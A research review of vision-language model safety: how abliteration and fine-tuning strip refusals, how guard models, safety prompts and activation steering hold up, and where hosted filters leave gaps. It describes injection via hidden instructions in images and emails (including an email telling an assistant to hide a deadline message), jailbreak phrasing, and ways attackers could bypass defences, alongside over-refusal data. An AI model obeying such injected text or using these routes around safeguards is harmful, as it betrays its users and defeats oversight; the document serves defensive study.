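A model can remain capable after its refusals are removed, which makes stripped models a bigger problem. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared fine-tuning on harmful data with direct weight editing on six text-only models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Harmful fine-tuning lowered their scores on general tests by 13.4% on average, and weight editing by only 2.2%.

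The two methods differed even more in how often the models made things up. When Halloran asked the models to summarise long dialogues, harmful fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by 41.2 percentage points on average, while abliteration lowered it slightly. A model that answers every request but invents much of the answer is less useful to a criminal, so a low refusal rate is more likely to exaggerate the danger after fine-tuning than after abliteration.

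Young's results on newer and larger models are similar. Across 42 edited models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some losses on individual tests were larger, such as 13.2 points on one programming test for an edited OLMo model. Someone who tries several edits can discard those that damage the model.

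Halloran also found cases in which editing a model's weights to remove refusals changed little. A small Qwen3 reasoning model, trained to work through problems before answering, refused 81.2% of harmful requests before editing and 70.6% after. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of the requests in a general test of harmful prompts, but it had hardly any safeguard against requests for help with cyberattacks. It gave helpful answers to 98.1% of 1,000 such requests, and editing raised that figure to only 98.6%.

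### How vision training weakened early models

Developers can lose safeguards before releasing a model, when they turn a text model into a VLM. Most VLMs start as text models that have already had safety training. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared several early VLMs with the text models they were built on, giving both the same text requests without images. Llama2-7B-Chat complied with none of a standard set of harmful requests, but MiniGPT-v2, which was built on it, complied with 19%. LLaVA-v1.5-7B complied with 26.5% of another set of unsafe requests, compared with 9.5% for its original text model.

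One cause of the safety loss was the training data, much of which other language models had written. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, including sexual material and insults aimed at religions. Zong and colleagues removed these and retrained the model. The smaller LLaVA improved only from 26.5% to 22.5%, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA improved from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to the 5.5% of its text model. Harmful examples therefore explain some of the loss, but most of it remained in the smaller model. This suggests that the model lost its earlier safety training as it learned to handle images.

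Zong and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so the percentages probably overstate the harm. They also found that fine-tuning on about 3,000 safety examples with images made the VLMs much safer, with little or no loss of helpfulness. A developer that checks its finished VLM can thus fix weak safeguards before release, and some developers now include safety in the later stages of training. Google, for example, used rewards for safety when it trained the chat version of Gemma 3. The weakness of 2023's VLMs is therefore not a reliable guide to today's.

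### What ordinary fine-tuning does

People who adapt a model after release rarely repeat its safety training. A company might fine-tune a model on its customer correspondence to improve the tone of its replies and never think about refusals. In a similarly harmless setup, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small text-only models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public collections of general questions and answers, without any safety-related examples. When tested on 440 unsafe requests, the models were substantially more likely to help than before in every case.

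The size of the effect varied with the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, so the harm seems to come mainly from the new content or style of the human-written answers, not from the fine-tuning process itself.

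A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that the loss of safety can be temporary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four text-only models on tasks with answers they could check, such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmful answers usually became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common again. By the fifth pass, two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average. Accuracy on the task was generally highest at the end, so a company would be most likely to use the last version.

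Some of the apparent harm came from errors by the automatic safety judge. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter answered dangerous questions the same way, and the judge classed many of these useless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a judge of harmfulness and a judge of compliance could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuned models. The two studies used different training data and relied mainly on different judges, so their results can both be right. Fine-tuning on harmless data does not reliably destroy safeguards, but the risk is worth testing for, especially in small models.

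The models researchers fine-tune for their own experiments may also differ from those that people publish. Han and Takahashi audited twelve published text-only models related to Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, comparing each with the official chat model of its family. On their combined safety tests, the eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the official model. But one of the eight was Meta's version from before chat training, which never had the safeguards. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The four Qwen models scored an average of 0.7 points higher than their official model.

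Individual models varied widely around these averages. One Qwen derivative for programming lost 13.5 points, while another, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5. The second also scored 29.7 points worse on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so it had probably become more likely to refuse requests in general. Han and Takahashi describe the overall pattern as "not a uniform safety collapse". They chose well-documented models of many kinds, including some that were unsafe by design, so their averages do not represent a typical derivative. But the results show that a company cannot infer a derivative's safety from its model family or purpose.

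*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also weakens the safeguards of models that take audio input. The most detailed experiment on VLMs used training data that included some harmful content.

### When the harmful examples contain pictures

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small VLM, on photographs of faces, each paired with a leading question about the person's character or way of life and an answer full of racial stereotypes. They then asked the model ordinary questions about 250 unrelated pictures to see whether the damage had spread beyond the subject of the training. Another AI model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 (none) to 100 (most extreme), counting stereotyping, hostility and dishonesty as well as compliance with harmful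 requests.

Gemma3-4B scored 1.37 before fine-tuning and 70.71 after training on 1,500 harmful examples. When 10% of the examples were harmful and the rest benign, it scored 39.12, so a tenth of the harmful material did more than half of the damage. A company that collects training data without checking it could plausibly end up with such a mixture.

Gulati and Raval also gave 150 text-only prompts to the model trained entirely on harmful examples. It scored 41.19, compared with 70.71 on prompts with pictures. The gap was wider for the model trained with the smallest LoRA adapter, which scored 39.12 with pictures but only 1.19 on text. That text score was close to the level before training, so a text-only test would have missed the problem.

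The same score, 39.12 with the same margin of error, appears for both the mixture with 10% harmful data and the smallest adapter trained on 100% harmful data. This could be a coincidence, or a copying mistake that makes one of the two results wrong. Gulati and Raval took three answers to each question and kept only the worst, which raises the scores, but they report that averaging the three gives the same trends. They ran most of the work on a single small model and used an automatic judge.

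Under the judge's instructions, a false description of a picture also counts as a possible sign of misalignment. In one published example, the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the image, and the judge gave it 95. Such an error may show that fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to describe pictures, much as the single-letter answers did in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. These errors can occur only in the test with images, so they may account for part of the gap between the two tests. Gulati and Raval also used different questions in the two tests. Asking the same questions with and without images would have isolated the effect of the picture.

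Even so, the gap makes sense, because every harmful example in the training set included a photograph and the model may have learned to answer badly mainly when it sees one. Harmful training data without pictures might produce the opposite gap, though this experiment did not test that. Safety tests of a fine-tuned VLM should therefore include both the kinds of input it was trained on and the kinds its users will send. A poor result on a text-only safety test is a good reason to hold a VLM back, but a good result is weak evidence of how the model will behave when shown a picture.

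The audits by Fraser, Vishnubhotla, Han and their colleagues all used text, as did Young's tests, even though Qwen3.8-27B accepts images. This limits how far their findings apply to VLMs. If the pattern in Gemma3-4B is common, a text-only audit of image-capable derivatives would miss some of the damage.

Attempts to repair the model only partly worked. Gulati and Raval took the model that had scored 70.71 and fine-tuned it again on about 2,000 safe examples from a different subject, which lowered its score to 40.79. They also tried an inference-time defence, which pushed the model's activations away from the harmful pattern without changing its weights. The best version lowered the score to 50.36, but an equally strong push at another layer barely helped, probably because it made the answers less coherent. A company that still had the original Gemma3-4B would do better to return to it and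 clean the training data.

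## How well do inference-time defences for vision-language models work?

Inference-time defences can stop many harmful requests to a VLM, often with little overhead, but no method tested so far works best on every model. How well a defence appears to work depends on how researchers count refusals and whether they check its effect on harmless requests. All the results below assume a cooperative deployer who leaves the defence on.

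The four main families act on different parts of the system.

| Defence | What goes in | What the system computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | The image and the request, sometimes with the VLM's answer | A label or a risk score | The request or answer passes, or the operator's system blocks it |
| Safety prompt | The image and the request, plus a standing instruction | Nothing beyond the usual answer | An answer influenced by the instruction |
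| Image-to-text conversion | The image and the request | A written description that replaces the image | An answer based on text alone |
| Activation steering | The VLM's activations as it processes the request | A correction to the activations at one layer | An answer based on the corrected activations |

Most tests of these defences use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals. In jailbreaks aimed at vision-language models, the harmful content is often in the image.

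### Guard models

A guard for VLMs is usually a small VLM itself. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a guard can judge: the image alone, the image with the user's request, and the image and request with the answer. The verdicts can differ. A photograph of a kitchen knife is harmless, a question about how to hurt someone with it is harmful, and a refusal to answer is harmless. Many guards produce a risk score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

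Researchers usually summarise a guard's accuracy as an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P, the precision, is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and R, the recall, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. If half the items in a test are harmful, a guard that flags everything scores 67%, so a score near 67% can be poor.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the same tests on ten existing multimodal guards. Meta's Llama Guard 4 averaged 74.4% on four text-only tests but only 45.1% on seven tests with images. Its lowest scores were 26.4% and 18.3%, on two tests of harmful pictures. The best of the ten, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, averaged 75.6% on the tests with images, and the team's own new guard reached 79.7%.

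*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports a similar 47.4% for Llama Guard 4 on multimodal requests, but *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports 79.55% on a test that covers a VLM's written reasoning as well as its answers. An operator therefore cannot rely on a single published score, especially because all three tests come from teams introducing their own guards.

### Missed harm and false alarms

A guard can let harmful requests through or block harmless ones, and a single F1 score does not separate these errors. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both on nearly 184,000 samples, testing eight guards and seven general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. Most of the 15 accept text, images, audio and video. The table gives image results for five of the models and the average for all 15.

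| Model | Missed: harmless picture and text that are harmful together | Missed: jailbreak pictures | False alarms: ordinary pictures | False alarms: ordinary pictures with jailbreak-like wording | False alarms: blank pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 92% | 65% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 27% | 7% | 21% | 74% | 0% |
| MultiGuard | 49% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general-purpose) | 29% | 15% | 2% | 37% | 0% |
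| MiMo-V2.5 (general-purpose) | 42% | 30% | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 61% | 32% | 17% | 46% | 26% |

For the false-alarm tests, Wang, Chen and colleagues added stock phrases from jailbreak collections, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown, to ordinary pictures. These requests were harmless, but the models flagged 46% of them on average. They also replaced the pictures in harmful requests with blank ones. MultiGuard still flagged 79% of these, so it must have been reacting to something other than the picture, probably the wording.

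OmniGuard-7B seldom raised a false alarm but missed most of the harmful content. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B missed much less but flagged a fifth of ordinary pictures. Its developers' results give little indication of such false alarms. The smaller 3B version, for which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.75% on text requests, flagged 69% of the ordinary pictures with jailbreak-like wording in the *Omni-UBench* test. The two general-purpose models balanced missed harm and false alarms better, but MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, so it is expensive to use for checking every request.

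Even a small false-alarm rate matters when most users are honest. If ten in every 10,000 requests are harmful, then at the table's error rates for jailbreak and ordinary pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch eight or nine of the ten and also block about 200 harmless requests. An operator might accept that for a children's app but not for a tool that radiologists use all day.

Some of the errors are matters of judgement. When people chose how an assistant should handle each case in *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the first two annotators agreed 85.5% of the time. *Guarding with Judgment* argues that a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" is too crude. Suppose someone asks where the lift is and sends a photograph showing flames and smoke. Directions to the lift would be dangerous, but a refusal would leave the person without help in a fire. The useful response is to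 warn them and direct them to a safe way out.

The JudiAct guard chooses between allowing a request, adding a warning, asking for clarification and refusing. It first writes short notes on what the input establishes, what condition the help depends on and which rule applies, then checks them against the original picture and text. It handles harmless requests more sensibly than a plain refusal would. On MM-SafetyBench, a public set of harmful requests with pictures, JudiAct cut the share of successful attacks from 40.78% to 25.30%, so about a quarter still succeeded.

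### What guards cost to run

The relative memory overhead of a separate guard depends largely on the size of the VLM it protects. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, so adding it to a 9-billion-parameter VLM more than doubles the number of parameters the operator has to keep in memory. The increase is proportionally small for a VLM with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Timing is a further problem, because most chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it. A guard that waits for the complete answer may act after the user has already read the harmful part, but checking the unfinished answer repeatedly takes more compute. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tries to limit that compute with a guard of only 2 billion parameters that gives a score without writing out any reasoning.

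*PGuard* avoids the second model by reading the activations that the VLM computes anyway. At each token t, it combines the activations from several layers into one list of numbers,

x_t = Σᵢ g_{t,i} h_{t,i},

where h_{t,i} is the activation at the i-th chosen layer and g_{t,i} is the weight that a small trained component gives to that layer. A classifier then turns x_t into a probability for each type of risk, and the operator's system can stop the answer as soon as one of them crosses its threshold. This added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a VLM with 122 billion parameters.

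On the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, *PGuard* reports an F1 of 74.1% for multimodal requests, compared with 47.4% for Llama Guard 4 and 63.8% for an earlier method that also reads activations. Using such a guard requires access to the VLM's activations, which an operator can get from any open-weight model but not from a closed model behind an API. The operator must also train the guard separately for each VLM, since the same activations can mean different things in different models.

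### Safety prompts

A safety prompt, or standing instruction, needs no second model and only adds some extra tokens to process. Its main weakness is that it can make the VLM worse at answering harmless questions.

*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety prompt on LLaVA-1.5. The prompt cut the average success rate of eight kinds of attack from 62.8% to 21.2%, but it also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of harmless questions about pictures, from 28.1 to 9.2. When a classifier added the prompt only to requests that looked harmful, the MM-Vet score recovered to 27.8 and the attack success rate stayed at 21.2%.

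The same instruction can also affect models very differently. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) told five VLMs to ignore the image and compared a plain wording with a more emphatic one.

| VLM | Refused without the instruction | Plain wording | Emphatic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
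| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5% | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 18.8% | 20.8% | 81.2% |

The plainly worded instruction was enough for Qwen2.5-VL, slightly counterproductive for both LLaVA models, and almost useless for Pixtral until Yin and colleagues made it more forceful. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the instruction alone, so an operator has to test the exact wording on the exact model.

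It is also unclear why the instruction works. On one set of harmless picture questions, Qwen2.5-VL answered 73.5% correctly both with and without the instruction, but only 26.5% when it was given no picture. The model evidently still used the images it had been told to ignore. The instruction may just make it more cautious when a request looks suspicious.

### Converting the image to text before answering

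VLMs often refuse a harmful request in text but comply when part of it arrives as a picture. ECSO, a defence published in 2024, tries to exploit this difference. The VLM first answers normally, and ECSO then prompts the same VLM to check whether its answer is harmful. If the VLM flags the answer, ECSO replaces the picture with a written description and has the VLM answer again from text alone.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested ECSO on five recent VLMs with jailbreaks from the HADES collection. With ECSO, Molmo2's refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 73.2%, but no other model's rate rose by more than 5.2 percentage points.

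ECSO's weak point is the self-check, in which the VLM judges its own answer without seeing the picture. The VLM therefore cannot recognise harm that only the picture reveals, and if the answer passes the check, ECSO never replaces the picture with a text description. Models also differ in how well they recognise their own harmful answers. ECSO left scores on academic picture questions almost unchanged because it seldom intervened. When it intervenes by mistake, the user gets an answer based on a description, which may omit the detail the question was about.

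Checking and rewriting answers also takes time. Zeng and colleagues timed ETA, another defence that evaluates answers and corrects unsafe ones, on LLaVA-1.5. Responses to harmful requests took an average of 20.45 seconds with ETA, compared with 4.26 without it. Responses to harmless requests took 4.27 seconds instead of 1.71.

### Steering internal activations

In the simplest version of steering, the defence picks one layer of the decoder and subtracts a fixed direction from the activation there:

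h′ = h − α s d.

In this formula, h is the original activation at the chosen layer and h′ is the corrected one, which the later layers process as usual. The direction d is a unit vector with as many entries as h. The step size for this request is s, and α is the overall strength of the defence, which is 0 when the defence is off and 1 at its normal setting.

Most steering defences differ mainly in how they choose d. Yin and colleagues' main method processes each calibration request twice, once as text alone and once with a harmless picture, and records how the activation changes. It scales these changes to the same length and averages them to get d. For a new request, s is the length of the corresponding change. The defence therefore subtracts roughly as much as the new picture added, in the average direction found during calibration. A direction calculated from harmless pictures is a reasonable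 choice because harmful pictures shift the activations in much the same direction. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average directions for harmless and harmful pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.949.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on 63 jailbreak requests that they had not used to calculate the direction:

| Condition on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Request without the image | 100% |
| Request with the image, no defence | 15.9% |
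| Request with the image, defence on | 61.9% |
| Request with the image, random direction of the same size | 15.9% |

The model refused 100% of the requests as text because Yin and colleagues had selected requests that it refused in that form. The useful comparison is between 10 refusals out of 63 without the defence and 39 with it. The random control rules out the simpler explanation that any large disturbance at this layer would make the model refuse. In tests of five VLMs at three layers each, the chosen direction beat the random one in 13 of 15 settings.

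The method also takes little compute. Calibration took minutes on one GPU and used between 50 and 97 requests with harmless pictures. At run time, the system performs one subtraction and runs the model once without the image to find s. An operator can skip that extra run by using an average value instead. Accuracy on English multiple-choice questions about pictures fell by 2.6 points in the worst setting and by about 1 point or less in the others. Multiple-choice tests could miss subtler damage, such as vague or clumsy writing.

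### Why no method won everywhere

Yin and colleagues compared their steering direction with two others based on published methods and with the instruction to ignore the image, looking for the largest gain in refusals with the least loss of accuracy. On LLaVA-1.5, their direction tied with one that isolates the extra effect of jailbreak images. That second direction did best on Qwen2-VL-2B but reduced refusals at one layer of Pixtral-12B. The instruction did best on Qwen2.5-VL. On Pixtral, it often increased refusals at least as much as steering did, but it lowered accuracy by about 4 points in one of the two tests.

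Yin and colleagues also found that a direction calculated on one VLM did not work on another. They swapped the directions of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, which was possible because the two models' activations have the same length, and neither model refused more often. An operator who moves to a new VLM therefore has to calibrate and test the defence again, and may find that a different method works better.

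The comparison only partly tests the two published methods, because Yin and colleagues rebuilt the methods' directions without the training procedures around them. Both might do better in their original form. All five VLMs are also fairly small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain which method would suit a much larger model.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Pushing every request towards refusal would inconvenience honest users, so some newer methods adjust the push to the request. Zeng and colleagues' SafeSteer starts from the difference that a safety prompt makes to the VLM's activations. It keeps mainly the five directions in which such differences vary most, to reduce noise. A small classifier estimates the probability p that the request is malicious, and the strength of the push is

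α = α₀(2p − 1),

where α₀ is the maximum strength. If p is above one half, the system pushes the activations towards safety and also adds the safety prompt. If p is below one half, α is negative and the system pushes the other way, towards fuller answers. This helps honest users, but a harmful request that the classifier mistakes for a harmless one gets a push in the wrong direction.

On LLaVA-1.5, SafeSteer cut the average attack success rate from 62.8% to 5.9%, as judged by GPT-4o. The MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 28.1 to 29.8. Response time rose from 1.71 to 2.05 seconds for harmless requests but fell from 4.26 to 2.42 seconds for harmful ones, presumably because refusals are short.

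Steering produced only part of this result. Applying the safety prompt just to suspicious requests had already cut attack success to 21.2%, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the total reduction. The test was also narrow, since it used the same 40 questions about illegal activity in eight forms.

The classifier separated these attacks from MM-Vet questions almost perfectly, but MM-Vet questions are not worded like attacks. In the *Omni-UBench* test, many guards wrongly flagged harmless requests that were worded like attacks, and SafeSteer might make the same mistake.

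### Borrowing a refusal direction from text

Examples of harmful text are much easier to collect than examples of harmful requests with pictures. D'Incà and colleagues therefore asked whether a refusal direction calculated from text alone would also work on images. Their method, MARS, calculates this direction by subtracting the average activation for accepted text requests from the average for refused ones. When a new request resembles the refused ones, MARS shifts its activations further in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

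The comparison did not work well at first, because simply including a picture made a request look like one the model should refuse. D'Incà and colleagues solved much of the problem by measuring the average activation for randomly coloured images, which contain nothing meaningful, and subtracting it before making the comparison. Without this step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures.

In tests of the complete MARS method, five VLMs were asked to describe safe and unsafe pictures. They also took MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, to check whether MARS harmed their general abilities.

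| VLM | Unsafe pictures refused, before and after | Safe pictures refused, before and after | MMMU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2%, 43.3% | 0.1%, 1.3% | 39.8%, 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2%, 68.1% | 0.1%, 7.3% | 50.1%, 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2%, 70.4% | 0.5%, 10.3% | 51.3%, 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2%, 78.5% | 0.1%, 2.2% | 50.8%, 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9%, 51.1% | 0.1%, 0.6% | 50.8%, 38.2% |

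The refusal direction carries over from text to pictures in all five models, but the side effects vary. InternVL 3.5 refused to describe one safe picture in ten. Qwen3.5 hardly ever refused a safe picture, but it lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU. D'Incà and colleagues call its over-refusal "modest", which seems to understate a loss of that size. Either test alone would have missed the problem in one of these two models.

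More refusals are not always an improvement in this test, because the models only had to describe the pictures, and a content moderator or a blind person may need a description of an unpleasant image. HADES pairs pictures with harmful instructions, so its results are better evidence of protection against misuse. MARS raised refusal rates on HADES for all five models, to between 59.2% and 99.5%.

### How large the gains really are

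Yin and colleagues scored their steering defence in two ways and got very different results. The first was to search the start of each answer for stock refusal phrases, as many studies of refusal do. By that count, the defence raised refusals by an average of 41 percentage points across the 15 settings. When a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was a refusal, the average gain was only 8 points.

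The two methods' results differed most for the VLMs without any defence. By the phrase count, these models refused between 11% and 32% of the requests. By the judge's count, they refused between 81% and 95%, because it also treated evasive answers and changes of subject as refusals. The judge's high baseline left little room for a defence to improve on. The two methods gave the same verdict on only 43% of the answers. By both methods, though, the defence helped in most settings and the random direction did not. The evidence that steering works is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of its effect.

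Neither count measures harm directly. D'Incà and colleagues' results on HADES help because they include both refusals and the share of answers that a guard model judged safe.

| VLM | Refusals, before and after MARS | Gain (points) | Answers judged safe, before and after MARS | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.9%, 59.2% | 41.3 | 37.4%, 82.1% | 44.7 |
| Molmo2 8B | 17.2%, 95.8% | 78.6 | 41.0%, 97.6% | 56.6 |
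| InternVL 3.5 8B | 16.7%, 88.3% | 71.6 | 62.6%, 79.8% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.0%, 98.3% | 36.3 | 92.0%, 99.6% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.3%, 99.5% | 34.2 | 91.2%, 99.8% | 8.6 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the extra refusals replaced answers that the guard had already judged safe. For Gemma 3, safety rose about as much as refusals did. A published rise in refusals can therefore mean a large or small reduction in harm, depending on how safe the VLM's answers already were. The guard misclassifies some answers, so the safety gains are also estimates.

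Results can vary between runs even when the scoring method stays the same. In another of Yin and colleagues' runs, on the same model and layer, the steered LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 34.9% of requests instead of 61.9%, which cut the gain from 46 points to 19. They explain that this run included requests used to calculate the direction, which is puzzling because such requests would normally make a defence look better. In a third run, with 40 requests, the model refused 32.5%. Doubling the steering strength in that run raised refusals to 72.5%, but Yin and colleagues did not report how this affected responses to harmless questions.

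They also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the defence or know its direction. They note that an attacker who knew the direction could design a picture that weakens the effect, but they left that test to future work. The assumption is less safe for an open-weight VLM than for a closed one, because an attacker can download the same model and, if the operator uses a published method, calculate a similar direction in minutes.

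## Who is still protected by deployment-side defences after release?

When a model's weights are public, anyone who runs a copy can decide whether to use filters. Deployment-side defences still protect people who use the model through a deployer that uses them, but they can't stop someone who runs a private copy to cause harm.

Suppose a firm uses an open-weight VLM to build an assistant that reads its customers' emails and attachments, and adds a guard model. The firm is a cooperative deployer and its customers are ordinary users. A fraudster who has no account with the firm can reach the assistant by emailing a customer an invoice image with hidden instructions. Another criminal can download the same VLM and run it without the guard.

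| Case | Who decides whether the defence stays on | What the people involved want |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperative deployer serves the public | The deployer, sometimes within limits that its cloud host sets | A useful product that does not harm customers or embarrass the firm |
| An ordinary user sends a request | The deployer | The deployer wants safe answers and few complaints; the user wants help and may resent a false alarm |
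| An outsider attacks through an image or document | The deployer | The deployer wants to stop the attack; the outsider wants the model to act against its user |
| A person runs the weights to cause harm | That same person | Answers without refusals or records |

The firm's guard can help with its own customers and with the fraudster's invoice, because the firm controls the guard and has reasons to keep it on. A criminal who runs the weights can turn off any defence meant to stop them.

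### How people run open-weight models

A good deal of open-weight use goes through hosted services, where somebody could add a filter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models. Open-weight models' share of the tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. Traffic rose when major open models came out and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests developers were using them in products, not just trying them out.

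OpenRouter has since grown much larger, handling 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of these, or 53%. Many Chinese models are open-weight but some are not, so the 53% is not an updated figure for the open-weight share.

Neither figure describes all use of AI models, because OpenRouter's data covers only the requests that pass through it. The one-third share could be too high, because it leaves out ChatGPT and other closed services that people use directly, or too low, because it leaves out everyone who runs an open model on their own machines. The figures also combine text-only and multimodal models.

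Some privately run models are visible from outside because their owners have left them open to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models locally. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that accepted requests from anywhere.

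Far fewer machines were open at any one time than the researchers saw in total. They saw 36% of the machines only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. About 22% of all the machines offered a model that could read images, and 48% offered one that could use tools, such as other software or a file system.

At least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, had a standing instruction for the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number with deliberately disabled safeguards must be higher, because the scan could read only some of the instructions and a model with its safeguards removed doesn't need one. Most of the other owners had never installed a filter, probably out of carelessness rather than malice.

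A stranger who finds such a machine can use it without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. Unless the owner has added protections, the only safeguards are those in the weights. If the machine reads images and uses tools, an outsider could also send it a picture containing hidden instructions. Deployment-side defences would help, but owners would have to know they needed them.

These machines are not a representative sample of local use, since a scan can only find computers that accept outside requests. They also aren't all home computers, as SentinelLABS traced 32% of them to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and residential networks.

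### Which hosts add filters by default

Cooperative deployers often rent a model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves. The company's default settings then matter a great deal, because busy deployers may never change them.

Microsoft has the strictest default of the hosts considered here. Its Foundry platform filters the text going into and out of the models Azure sells, except audio models, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. In the older version of the platform, the filters are also on by default, but a customer can disable them for an individual deployment, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. A customer who connects to the model through a different programming interface gets no filter unless they add one.

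A default filter may also skip images. In the older version of Foundry, Microsoft checks only text for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 vision models. A harmful request printed in a photograph would get past the input filter, although the output filter might still catch the answer.

Assistants that use tools can have another gap. Foundry lets a customer give an assistant its own filter settings, which replace those of the underlying model. If the new settings don't include checks on what the tools return, Microsoft doesn't scan that material, even though outsiders can hide instructions in a web page or document that a tool retrieves. The checks on tools were still in preview, meaning Microsoft had not fully released them.

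Amazon Web Services (AWS) leaves more of the decision to customers. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes configurable filters for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Since April 2026, a company's central security team has been able to impose these filters on all the company's Bedrock accounts, so that one product team can't leave them out (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). AWS advertises that the filters block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, which is a best case and not an average.

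AWS also runs automated checks for images of child sexual abuse, whether or not the customer has set up filters. Otherwise, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for what they and their users send and generate. It also says that when a classifier flags a request to one of OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but that the open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt. Running an open model on a large cloud service therefore doesn't necessarily restore the monitoring that its developer gave up by publishing it.

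Google offers a managed version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight VLM. Unlike the managed versions of earlier Llama models, it doesn't run Llama Guard, according to Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B-128E*. Customers who want the guard must deploy it separately and send it the prompts and responses. Even then, some requests would be too large for Llama Guard, which accepts one image and 128,000 tokens of context, whereas Maverick accepts up to three images and about 524,000 tokens. Customers would have to restrict these requests, split them up or leave part of them unchecked.

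Other hosts have also made filtering a choice for the developer. Meta's *Moderations* describes a safety check that developers call separately from the model. Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced a guard for more than 100 open models. Developers could turn it on with a single setting, but they still had to think to do so.

A product built on an open VLM may have no filter even when everyone means well. The developer may expect the host to provide one, the host may leave it to the customer, and the customer may assume it is already there. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through several organisations in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable when something goes wrong.

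### Why public weights can make a deployer's defences more valuable

Outsiders often attack through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested 13 models against these attacks, including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

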